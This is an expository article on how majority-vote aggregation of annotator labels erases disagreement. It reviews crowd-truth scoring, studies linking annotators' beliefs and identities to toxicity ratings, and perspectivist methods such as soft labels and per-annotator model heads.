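# Annotator bias and the loss of disagreement in majority-vote labels

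## Majority-vote labels and the argument against a single correct answer

Data annotation means attaching labels to examples so that developers can train or test a machine-learning system on them. A company that wants software to find toxic comments collects several thousand comments and pays people, called annotators, to mark each one as toxic or not. Those marks determine what counts as toxic for the software. Chatbot developers also rely on annotators to judge which responses are unsafe or which of two responses is better.

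Annotators often disagree. Suppose a forum user writes "Typical of you people, always wanting something for nothing" under a news story, and five annotators read it. Three see ordinary rudeness and answer "not toxic". Two read "you people" as an insult to an ethnic group and answer "toxic". Most training software is designed for one answer per post, so someone has to combine the five, which researchers call aggregation. The standard method is the majority vote, which keeps the most common answer. The post goes into the dataset as "not toxic", and nothing in the dataset distinguishes it from a post that all five annotators found harmless.

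Developers then treat the label as ground truth, the correct answer that the system should reproduce, although a vote cannot establish that the label is correct. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) define ground truth as the true value of the concept behind the label, and add that this value may be unknown or contested for any given example. Teams therefore substitute "gold labels", which often come from experts, or "silver labels", which aggregate annotators' answers.

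Teams usually judge their labels by how often annotators agree. The simplest score is the percentage of examples on which two annotators gave the same answer, but it is misleadingly high when one answer is rare. If two people each mark 10 of 100 posts as toxic, and 5 of those posts are the same, they agree on 90 posts. Two people marking posts at random at the same rates would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) gives the formula as (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. In this example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

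High agreement does not guarantee correct labels, because annotators who all misread an instruction in the same way will agree perfectly. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers with annotation experience. Most of those who had managed projects knew about this limitation but still pursued high agreement scores because they expected outsiders to demand them.

### What a vote cures and what it erases

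Majority voting is well justified when the question has a factual answer. Suppose annotators must say whether a post names a sitting politician, each is right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority vote of three annotators is right if all three are right (0.75³ = 0.422) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.422), so it is right 84.4% of the time, and larger panels do better.

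Now suppose annotators are asked whether a post is offensive. Nobody makes mistakes, but 25% of the annotator pool sincerely disagrees with the other 75%. The post gets the minority's label only when annotators from that 25% happen to make up most of the panel.

| Annotators per post | Vote gives the correct answer, if each annotator is right 75% of the time | Vote gives the minority's answer, if 25% of the pool holds it |
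|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| 15 | 98.3% | 1.7% |

Each row adds up to 100% because the same mathematics applies to random errors and to differing views. Someone who sees only a count of eleven votes to four cannot tell whether the four made mistakes or held a different view. Recruiting more annotators, the usual response to unreliable labels, corrects random errors about facts, but when the pool holds two views, it removes what is left of the smaller group's view from the labels. Over a whole dataset, random errors leave a different annotator outvoted each time, while differing views leave the same people outvoted nearly every time. With panels of fifteen, those people would decide the label for about 17 in every 1,000 contested posts.

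These figures are this reference's own calculation. They assume, for simplicity, that each panel is a random, independent draw from a large pool, that there are only two possible answers, and that every member of a group gives the same answer. Members of real groups don't always agree, and a minority view often has some support outside the group most associated with it. Annotators who share a confusing instruction also make the same mistake, so adding more of them helps less than the table suggests.

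*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) explains that majority voting assumes all annotators are equally reliable and make errors at random. The paper notes that these assumptions do not always hold, especially in crowdsourcing, where many people do small paid tasks online. It still rates majority voting as a strong baseline, but repeats a 2011 warning that the method might override valid minority views.

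### Aroyo and Welty's seven myths

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued against the single correct answer, drawing on experiments with medical text. Crowd workers read a sentence with two highlighted terms and chose the relation it expressed from a list that included treats, causes, prevents, side effect, "none" and "other". Aroyo and Welty named seven myths that guide the collection of such labels: every example has one true reading; disagreement is bad; detailed guidelines help; one annotator per example is enough; experts label better than lay people; all examples deserve equal weight; and a finished dataset stays valid permanently.

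The argument against a single correct answer starts from the premise that some sentences have more than one reasonable reading. For example, one sentence links gadolinium agents, given to patients with severe kidney failure, to signs of a fibrotic disease. Some annotators labeled the relation "side effect" and others "causes". The medical vocabulary behind the task defines a cause as strictly sufficient and a side effect as only possible, but neither experts nor lay annotators could tell which of the two a sentence expressed.

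Another premise is that annotators disagree more when a text is less clear, so a split vote carries information. Annotators all agreed on a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Another sentence described how DDT was used during the Second World War, when antibiotics were in short supply, to control the insects that carry typhus. Annotators split between "treats" and "prevents" because a reader can infer from the sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, but it never states this. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar pattern in twenty texts. Two crowd workers were 14 percentage points more likely to give different answers on the ten texts that had most divided a set of language models than on the ten where the models most agreed.

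If disagreement carries information, then suppressing it has a cost, and Aroyo and Welty went through the usual ways of doing so. Detailed guidelines raise agreement by forcing choices. One 2002 rulebook told annotators to treat geographic relations as static. A sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" therefore counted as locating her in the capital, though on one clear reading she is somewhere else. (Some projects adopt strict rules deliberately, to obtain one consistent policy.)

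Using a single annotator hides disagreement altogether, and they report that a single annotator often saw more than 90% of a dataset. To find out how many were needed, they gave 30 sentences to 10, 20 and 30 annotators each. The distribution of answers looked the same at 20 and 30 but different at 10, and in further experiments it stabilised at about 15 annotators per sentence. They expected the number to vary by subject, and it does. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, measured the quality of the resulting labels instead, and saw it level off at about 8 annotators for medical sentences, 5 for tweets and 10 for news events. Only the pattern of common answers settles at these numbers. A reading that 2% of annotators hold would be absent from about 74% of fifteen-person panels.

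The case against relying on experts is weaker than it first appears. With 30 crowd workers per sentence, the crowd's answers covered 91% of the experts' annotations, while the experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences. But 91% is easy to reach when a match requires only one of 30 workers, each of whom could select several relations. Where the experts did agree, the crowd's most popular answer covered 95% of their agreement, which is fairly good evidence for voting on clear sentences. Averaged over twelve relations, accuracy was 0.81 for the crowd and 0.79 for the experts, yet the experts led on seven of the twelve. The crowd's overall lead came from one relation, "associated with", where it scored 0.87 and the experts scored 0.31. Without that relation, the experts lead by 0.84 to 0.80.

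Some of the gap between experts and crowd workers came from the experts' medical knowledge rather than a difference in skill. One sentence said only that a physician had identified a relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts marked haemophilia as causing the disease because they knew that it does, while crowd workers read the sentence literally and marked no relation. Which answer is right depends on whether the labels are meant to record medical facts or what sentences express.

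### Scoring a sentence by its votes

Aroyo and Welty proposed keeping the whole distribution of answers, an approach they named crowd truth. For each sentence, they add up the votes for every relation to get a vector of vote counts. The sentence-relation score is the cosine of the angle between that vector and the unit vector for one relation. This equals the relation's vote count divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared vote counts.

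One of Aroyo and Welty's sentences received 13 votes for "symptom" and no others, so "symptom" scores 13/√169, or 1.0. Another received 4 votes for "causes", 3 for "associated with" and 4 for "other". "Causes" and "other" each score 4/√(16 + 9 + 16) = 4/√41, or about 0.62, and "associated with" scores about 0.47. A majority vote would have to break the tie and discard the other votes. Aroyo and Welty use a sentence's highest score as a measure of its clarity and weight the sentence by it, so that a system loses less for failing on sentences that people also had trouble with.

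The cosine score differs from an answer's share of the vote. Four votes in eleven is 36%, but the score is 0.62. The score also favours the leading answer. If nine of twelve annotators choose one answer and three choose another, the scores are 0.95 and 0.32, and the sentence is rated almost perfectly clear. The 0.32 still records the dissent of a quarter of the annotators, which a majority vote would discard.

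Dumitrache and colleagues tested whether such scores beat a majority vote, using F1, which combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the method finds. On medical sentences, crowd truth scored 0.91 and the majority vote 0.85. On news events, where annotators could highlight any words and few words were highlighted by half the panel, the scores were 0.96 and 0.54. The researchers reported each task at the cut-off score that performed best, and one of them settled the cases where crowd and experts disagreed; both choices helped crowd truth. When they used the expert labels alone as the standard, the majority vote did essentially as well as crowd truth on medical sentences but still did worse on the open-ended tasks.

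### From ambiguous sentences to outvoted people

None of this evidence concerns social minorities. An annotator who picked "side effect" over "causes" was not speaking for a group, and might have chosen differently the next day. Later researchers applied the argument to toxicity and safety labels, where the same people may be outvoted each time. Extending it this way requires separate evidence that answers vary systematically with identity or belief.

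The article's largest claim also goes beyond its data. Aroyo and Welty hold that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement and consensus. Their split votes show that a sentence about DDT is unclear, but not that the effect of antibiotics on typhus depends on a vote. They also compared accuracy and screened out careless annotators, and both practices presuppose that some answers are wrong. Besides, if consensus made truth, a minority view would be false by definition, which makes the claim a poor basis for protecting minority views. Högberg (2026) makes the narrower claim that people construct ground truths and that the one a project uses is only one of many it could have had, which still allows some to be worse than others.

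Screening out poor annotators can also remove people with rare views. Aroyo and Welty flag annotators as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and do not generally agree with any other annotator. They first set aside the least clear sentences, to avoid penalizing people for a bad batch, and report that their measures are more than 90% effective at finding poor work. Dissenters who agree with one another can pass this test, but a lone dissenter looks just like someone clicking at random. If 2% of a pool holds a view, about 23% of fifteen-person panels will contain exactly one person who holds it, and fewer than 4% will contain two or more.

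Other filters rely more heavily on the majority. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, scored each annotator by how often they matched the majority of the seven others who labelled the same post. The researchers had good reason to filter, because some prolific workers had submitted labels without reading the text. After those workers were removed and their posts relabelled, agreement rose from 0.75 to 0.87 in one batch and from 0.71 to 0.91 in another. The rise doesn't independently prove that the labels improved, because removing people who disagree tends to raise agreement whatever their reasons for disagreeing.

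### Three sources of disagreement

How to handle disagreement depends on why annotators disagree. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish operational failure, ambiguity and value pluralism as causes. They find apparent cases of each in a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of chatbot replies in 350 conversations. They trained a small rule-based model on each person's labels and compared its rules with those learned from expert labels.

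Operational failure means that annotators misunderstood or botched the task. Some marked a reply unsafe whenever the user had written something harmful, although the task was to judge the reply alone. Better training and quality control can fix this.

Instructions are ambiguous when they allow several readings. Some annotators marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the instructions did not specify whether deflection was acceptable. The policy needs clearer wording in this case.

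Value pluralism means that people hold different views of what is harmful. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered warmly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial annotators viewed the reply as unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues call for deliberation about how to accommodate the different perspectives in such cases. Experts also disagree with one another. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) traces disagreement among specialists to different clinical philosophies, which averaging scores cannot reconcile.

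The categories overlap, as Oesterling and colleagues concede. A rule that replies should encourage "a sense of brotherhood" is vague, and anyone who clarifies it has to take a side. Even the flat-Earth case could be classed as ambiguity, since it also depends on whether deflection is enough. Harvey and colleagues list better instructions as a possible remedy for subjectivity, but writing them for a contested case amounts to deciding in advance whose view the label will record.

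One easy way to help distinguish mistakes from settled views is to ask the same annotator the same question twice, since a mistake will often change the second time and a settled view should not. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported doing this.

### Pay penalties and model annotators

Disagreement can also be lost before anyone counts votes if annotators are afraid to enter their views, and storing every individual label will not recover it. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation published at seven computing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They argue that working conditions create part of the consensus in datasets. Annotators frequently report that requesters disapprove of subjective answers, and that departing from instructions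 leads to rejected payments and penalties across the platform. Some respond by guessing what the requester wants. Harvey and colleagues describe the same pressure from the managers' side, citing a study of managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, even where the task was probably unclear.

How much agreement arises this way is unknown. Munir and colleagues grouped papers by theme but did not estimate how common the penalties are. Their search terms included "invisible work" and "epistemic justice", and 187 of the 346 papers came from two conferences on human-computer interaction, a field whose researchers pay close attention to labour conditions.

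Munir and colleagues also describe how language models now do some of the labelling. In many projects a model proposes the label and a person checks it, and people are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disputing it. In other projects, models label alone. They warn of a loop in which developers train models on data that earlier models approved, and they cite evidence that models underestimate slights against disabled people that disabled people themselves recognise.

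The case for model annotators is still serious. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, agreement between language models and human annotators closely tracked agreement among the humans, while crowd workers matched the humans less well. This suggests that a model can replace a trained annotator more reliably than a cheap crowd can. But a model that closely matches the typical annotator can still leave out the views of people whom typical annotators would have outvoted.

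## How identity and belief shape toxicity labels, and who is outvoted

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) examined whether toxicity labels vary with who the annotators are. In two online studies, they asked annotators about themselves as well as about the text. For the first, in spring 2021, they recruited 641 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. About 85% were white and 13% Black, and 59% were liberal and 29% conservative.

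Every annotator rated the same 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, for example "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were in African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans but not limited to them, and had no swearing or prejudice. Five had swear words that weren't aimed at anyone, as in a complaint about mosquito bites. Annotators rated how offensive each post seemed to them, how offensive it could seem to anyone, and how racist it was. Sap and colleagues averaged the two offensiveness ratings, so their offensiveness score mixes an annotator's own reaction with a guess about other people's.

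The second study imitated an ordinary labelling project, with more posts and fewer annotators per post. It had 173 annotators and 571 posts from two existing toxicity datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post.

### Beliefs, race and three kinds of text

Annotators in the first study also answered questions about seven attitudes. The table gives the correlation between each attitude and the ratings. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation the two quantities have in common. A dash means the correlation was not statistically significant.

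| Attitude | What a high score means | Anti-Black posts rated racist | AAE posts rated racist | Vulgar posts rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | Denies racial inequality or resents minorities | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Harm of hate speech | Thinks offensive language harms its targets | 0.53 | – | – |
| Free offensive speech | Thinks even hateful speech should go uncensored | −0.47 | – | – |
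| Altruism | Values equality and care for the weak | 0.44 | – | – |
| Empathy | Tends to share other people's feelings | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | Values custom, duty and respect for elders | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Language purism | Believes in one proper English | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |

Annotators' beliefs predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts far better than their race did. Racist beliefs accounted for 26% of the variation in offensiveness ratings, while race accounted for about 1% (it would have been about 2% with equal numbers of Black and white annotators). Black annotators gave the posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5 and white annotators 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. The gap between women and men was about as large. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

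Some of the correlation with racist beliefs comes from overlap between the questions and the posts. One item on the scale states that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem in the United States, and one post says anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with the item is unlikely to call the post racist. Racist beliefs also correlated at 0.70 with conservative politics. Because Sap and colleagues tested each attitude separately, their results can't separate the effect of racist beliefs from that of conservatism more generally.

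The results for African American English (AAE) are much weaker. Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to find AAE posts more toxic, but Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found them. The estimated gap was 0.14 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.23 either way, judging by the group sizes. The study therefore rules out a large racial difference but not one the size of the gap on anti-Black posts. No attitude predicted how offensive annotators found AAE posts, and annotators' racist beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how racist they found the posts.

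Annotators' politics mattered more in the second study, whose AAE posts could also contain swearing and slurs. Conservative annotators rated these posts as more offensive and more racist, and the difference in racism ratings was particularly large for posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Annotators with racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. They also rated AAE posts as more offensive, but this difference fell just short of significance. Annotators' race had no significant effect on ratings for any type of text, though only about 35 of the annotators were Black.

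The vulgar posts show that annotators can disagree about toxicity for reasons other than prejudice. Traditionalists, conservatives and language purists found swearing more offensive than other annotators did, even when the subject was mosquito bites.

All these results are associations among American annotators and don't establish that beliefs cause ratings. Other scales might have given different results. An automatic detector chose the AAE posts for the second study, which may have skewed the selection.

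### The Perspective API case study

Developers train toxicity detectors on such ratings, so Sap and colleagues also examined whose ratings the scores from Perspective API, a widely used detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, resembled. They ran the 571 posts through it in October 2021. For anti-Black posts, its toxicity scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who were above average in racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of the other annotators.

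The p-value for this gap was 0.056, so chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 18 if there were no real difference. Sap and colleagues call the case study a pilot, but they conclude that Perspective seems to underestimate the toxicity of anti-Black posts in the way that annotators with racist beliefs do. Correlations cannot show underestimation, because they compare how two sets of scores rank the posts, and scores that are all far too low can still rank them correctly. Annotators who rate nearly every anti-Black post as racist also leave little variation for a detector to match, which could explain the lower correlation.

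Perspective's ratings resembled some annotators' more than others', although the evidence about racist beliefs and anti-Black posts is suggestive at best. Other comparisons gave stronger evidence. On AAE posts, Perspective matched women's racism ratings better than men's by 0.22 (p < 0.001). Of 80 comparisons across attitudes, identities and types of text, 13 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about four.

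Perspective is still running as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as its last day. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the service. They found that results shifted when its model was retrained without notice, so the 2021 correlations may not describe later versions. They also found that researchers had used Perspective to label data, filter training text and grade the resulting language models. An error in its scores could therefore enter a model's training data and go unnoticed when Perspective also graded the model.

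### How much demographics explain

Later analyses support the view that demographic categories alone explain little. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) re-analysed four datasets of harmful language. Its statistical model gave each text a baseline severity and each annotator a personal baseline, since some people rate everything more strictly. It also shrank small or uncertain effects towards zero. In two of the datasets, no annotator trait had a clear effect on its own. An earlier analysis had found demographic effects in one of these two, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that they may have disappeared because of the personal baselines.

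The effect of age on ratings depended on the post's content and the annotator's politics. In one dataset, older annotators' ratings depended more on whether a post contained hateful words. In another, the political divide widened with age, as older conservatives gave lower ratings and older liberals gave higher ones. Testing only for an overall effect of age would miss both patterns.

Maurer and colleagues also split the annotators of a third, international dataset into halves with similar demographics. Annotators' concern for protecting vulnerable people had an effect in both halves, but only about 50% of the effects the researchers found appeared in both. A project that recruits by demographic quota could therefore get noticeably different labels from a second panel with the same quotas.

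In the fourth dataset, the most consistent predictors of toxicity ratings were whether annotators were fine with seeing a post and whether they wanted it removed. These predictors explain little, because both questions are close to repeating the rating question. Maurer and colleagues describe their method as conservative, so the traits it filtered out may still have small effects.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, found more evidence that demographics affect ratings by studying polarization, in which ratings of the same post form separate clusters. They tested whether dividing annotators by a trait changed the polarization within groups more than dividing them at random did. Race had a significant effect in three of four datasets. In the fourth, the Sap dataset, only gender did, although neither gender nor race had predicted average ratings in Sap and colleagues'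 second study. Both results can hold because a group may rate some posts higher than other annotators do and some lower, and still have a similar average.

The polarization scores were small in the two sets of chatbot conversations, at most 0.13 in absolute value on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper's formula also conflicts with its explanation of what positive and negative scores mean. The results link race and gender to split ratings, but they therefore do not reliably show which groups disagreed with outsiders and which were divided internally.

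Members of a targeted group see more harm than outsiders in some cases and less in others. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), Asian annotators rated content about Asian people as more toxic than outsiders did, but Black annotators, LGBTQ+ annotators and women rated content about their own groups as less toxic than outsiders did.

### Who disagrees with the majority label

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how well majority labels represented each annotator by calculating Cohen's kappa between that person's labels and the majority labels for the same texts. In a dataset of emotions, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 for disgust. In a dataset where annotators judged whether texts were positive or negative, more than 450 of 1,481 had similarly low agreement. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that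 some of these annotators may have been careless or confused. But each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority label, which makes agreement look higher than it would against other people's votes alone.

Differences between social groups were much smaller. In the positive-or-negative task, the average kappa was 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, and scores did not differ significantly by gender or politics. Within each racial group, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.26. If scores are roughly normally distributed, there is about a 55% chance that a randomly chosen Black annotator agrees with the majority less than a randomly chosen white annotator does, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

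Prabhakaran and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for the racial gap, but their statistics appear to contain an error. They list 2,387 within-group degrees of freedom, but three groups drawn from 1,481 people allow at most 1,478. Either the analysis counted some annotators more than once or the number is a misprint. The annotators also labeled sentiment rather than toxicity, so the gap may not carry over to toxicity labels.

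### What group rules reveal

Kappa measures how often annotators disagree with the majority, but not what they disagree about. Oesterling and colleagues addressed this with annotator policy models, which are rule-based models trained on individuals' safety labels. They first had a language model mark which concepts from a fixed list, such as "false factual claims presented as true" or "model: changing the subject", appeared in each conversation. An algorithm then searched for combinations of concepts that predicted when a given annotator would answer "unsafe". The annotator's policy model predicts "unsafe" if a conversation contains any of these combinations, and "safe" otherwise.

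Because every model uses the same concepts, researchers can compare two annotators by listing the rules that only one of them has. Oesterling and colleagues tested this on two annotators simulated by a language model, one instructed to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe. The comparison correctly identified this difference.

They then applied the method to DICES, the dataset of 350 rated chatbot conversations. For each demographic group, they trained a model on the group's majority answers and compared its rules with those learned from the overall majority. Most groups had rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. These rules captured less of the disagreement for women, white people, college graduates and Generation Z. These were the largest groups in their categories, and their rules were already closer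 to the majority's.

One rule learned from college-educated annotators' labels covered a reply suggesting tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. These annotators labelled the reply unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less considered it safe. Some of the rules may reflect chance, because 350 conversations are few to learn them from. Training on a group's majority answer also discards disagreement within the group, so the method repeats, on a smaller scale, the problem it is meant to expose.

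Some apparent disagreement came only from misreading the task. Annotators who judged the whole conversation, rather than just the chatbot's reply, looked stricter than the experts. Restoring every outvoted label would also restore these mistakes.

Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's, so that a conversation counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. This can protect a group that sees a harm others miss, but it can't help a group that finds acceptable what the majority condemns, because the added rules can only add "unsafe" labels. For example, AAE speakers whose ordinary posts the majority labels toxic would need those labels removed.

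### Which outvoted view deserves weight

The anti-Black posts in the first study by Sap and colleagues include "Where is white history month?" Suppose that two Black annotators on a panel of five find it racist and the other three think it is a fair question. On another panel, three annotators find it racist and two who endorse racist beliefs do not. In both cases, the majority label omits the view of two annotators. If being omitted were by itself a reason to restore a view, it would apply equally to both pairs.

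Black and white annotators both rated the anti-Black posts well above the midpoint for offensiveness, and most annotators scored low on racist beliefs. Annotators with racist beliefs would therefore probably lose a majority vote on such posts more often than Black annotators would.

A "not toxic" vote does not prove that the annotator is prejudiced. The University of Kansas (2017), in *Research shows prejudice, not principle, often underpins 'free-speech defense' of racist language*, reported a correlation of 0.43 between racial prejudice and defending racist speech on free-speech grounds, which leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained. Some people may defend the right to post something on principle, and researchers cannot identify them from votes alone. It would help to ask annotators separately whether a post is racist and whether a platform should remove it.

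Choosing between the outvoted pairs depends on what the label is for. If a developer wants it to record harm to the people a post targets, then Black annotators' reports about anti-Black posts are direct evidence, while approval from people who share the prejudice is not. But given the ratings in *ModelCitizens*, deferring to Black annotators, LGBTQ+ annotators and women would often mean labelling content about them as less toxic.

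If we weight annotators by expertise, those who understand what a post means count for more. Someone who knows AAE can tell an ordinary idiom from an insult, whatever their race. Sap and colleagues recommend including AAE speakers, or people who understand that the dialect is not inherently toxic, as annotators. But expertise in language won't settle a dispute between people who understand a post equally well and disagree about whether it is wrong.

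Equal standing can support either pair, depending on what it means. If each annotator's judgement should count equally, as it already does in majority voting, people with racist beliefs have the same claim as everyone else. But if equal standing means that a platform should treat its users as equals, a developer can refuse to give weight to the view that Black people deserve less respect. That is a moral commitment that ratings alone cannot establish.

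Sap and colleagues leave open whose perspective a detector should adopt, but they urge developers to shift power to the targets of oppression. They describe African American English as "over-detected" as toxic and anti-Black content as "under-detected", which presupposes a standard for how much of each should be flagged. That standard is defensible on grounds of harm or equal treatment, but their correlations are not evidence for it.

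A developer who accepts one of these premises may still not get a single answer. When a Black speaker uses a reclaimed anti-Black slur, some Black readers may hear solidarity and others an insult, and all of them have a claim based on harm and on knowledge of the language. A majority vote among Black annotators would still overrule some of them.

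## Perspectivist methods that learn from individual annotators

Perspectivism is the view that, where disagreement is meaningful, developers should keep individual annotators' labels and use them to train and test models. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with the older practice of treating disagreement as noise.

Perspectivist methods differ in how much information they keep about annotators' answers. Soft labels record the distribution of answers. If two of three annotators mark a comment as sexist, its soft label assigns 67% to "sexist" and 33% to "not sexist". Individual labels also record which annotator gave which answer. Some methods add information about the annotators, such as their race or their opinions about online abuse, so that a model can learn how these relate to their answers.

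### What soft labels keep and lose

A classifier trained on majority labels learns to be as confident about a 2–1 split as about a unanimous vote. Soft labels replace the majority label with the share of annotators who chose each answer. If q is the share who answered "sexist" and p is the probability the model predicts for that answer, the usual training penalty is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). This is smallest when p equals q, so when two of three annotators answer "sexist", the model is trained to predict 67% rather than 100%.

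In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) tested training on soft labels and on individual labels, using 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each comment. Soft labels left overall F1 about the same, but moved predictions closer to the annotators' answers on contested comments and further from them on unanimous ones. Neither method produced a model that could reliably identify the contested comments.

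Three labels also give a poor estimate of a label distribution. If 80% of a community would call a comment sexist, a random panel of three will split 2–1 in favour of "sexist" 38% of the time and choose it unanimously 51% of the time.

Soft labels do not record which annotators disagree with each other across examples, no matter how many annotators there are. In the two invented datasets below, annotators A, B and C each label three posts.

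| Post | Dataset 1 (A, B, C) | Dataset 2 (A, B, C) | Soft label in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | toxic, toxic, not | not, toxic, toxic | 67% toxic |
| 2 | toxic, toxic, not | toxic, not, toxic | 67% toxic |
| 3 | toxic, toxic, not | toxic, toxic, not | 67% toxic |

The two datasets have identical soft labels. In the first, C dissents every time, as someone with a stricter idea of what counts as toxic might. In the second, each annotator dissents once, which looks more like random mistakes.

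### One output for each annotator

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) built a model that keeps individual labels throughout training. Their main dataset, the Gab Hate Corpus, contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators labeled as hate speech or not. The labels form a matrix with a row for each post and a column for each annotator. Each post has about three labels, so about 83% of the matrix is empty.

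A language model called BERT converts a post into 768 numbers that represent its content. These numbers go to 18 small output layers, called heads, one for each annotator. Each head estimates the probability that its annotator would call the post hateful.

Suppose annotators 2, 7 and 11 labelled the post. Training compares the predictions of those three heads with those annotators' labels and adds up the three errors. It then adjusts the three heads and the shared BERT encoder to reduce the total. The other fifteen heads don't change, but they also use the updated encoder. The model combines the 18 predictions only when it labels a new post, by taking a majority vote.

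The researchers call this design multi-task and compared it with three others. The baseline learns only from majority labels. The ensemble trains 18 complete copies of BERT, each on one annotator's labels, so what a copy learns from one annotator doesn't help predict another's labels. The multi-label version shares one encoder across annotators, like the multi-task model, but has a single final layer with 18 outputs.

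| Model | F1 against majority label | F1 against individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.32 | – | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 53.54 | 60.94 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 56.94 | 60.65 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.49 | 63.20 | 22.3 |

The ensemble probably did badly because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train a whole model. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues say the multi-task model did better than the multi-label one because of its separate heads. That explanation is doubtful, because each output of a single final layer already has its own weights, and the two designs can represent the same predictions. Details of training may explain the difference.

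Of the posts the multi-task model flagged, 59% were hateful according to the majority label, compared with 50% for the baseline. But it found only 60% of the posts that the majority labeled hateful, while the baseline found 69%. Raising the baseline's cut-off for flagging a post would also reduce false alarms and miss more hateful posts, so some of the multi-task model's gain over the baseline may come from a difference in cut-offs.

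Results were weaker on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts that 82 annotators labelled for emotions. The multi-task model beat the baseline on two of six emotions, joy and sadness, and trailed by four points on fear. Six annotators had contributed fewer than 100 training labels, and some had never marked a given emotion as present, so their heads had no positive examples of it. With only the 53 most active annotators, the multi-task model beat the baseline on four emotions. The ranges of scores largely overlapped in both comparisons. The paper's summary of "same or better performance" across seven tasks therefore depends on counting small losses as ties.

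### Disagreement as a warning sign

The separate predictions also indicate when annotators are likely to disagree. If a share p of the heads predict "hateful", the variance of their predictions is p(1 − p). This is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. A 2–1 split among three heads gives 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22.

On the Gab posts, the variance across the heads' predictions averaged 0.049 when the model's final answer matched the majority label and 0.170 when it did not. These values are roughly what you would get if one head in eighteen, or four in eighteen, predicted a different label from the rest. A platform could use the variance to decide which posts to send to human moderators.

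This works best for posts the model doesn't flag, where variance averaged 0.040 for correct answers and 0.141 for wrong ones. For posts it flags, the averages were closer together, at 0.140 and 0.199. A platform doesn't need individual heads for this, however. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also trained a model to predict the amount of disagreement directly, and its predictions tracked real disagreement about as well.

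### What the headline score leaves out

The main F1 score measures how well a model reproduces the majority vote that perspectivists criticise. A head could perfectly predict an annotator who is constantly outvoted without changing any final answer. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* notes that most perspectivist papers still evaluate against aggregated labels. These labels are also unstable here, since each comes from about three people, while the model's answer comes from a vote of eighteen heads.

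Scoring against individual labels, which gives an F1 of 63.20, is closer to the stated goal. But the researchers don't report this score for the baseline, which they could have computed by using the same prediction for every annotator. The score also pools all labels, so the annotators who labeled the most items count most.

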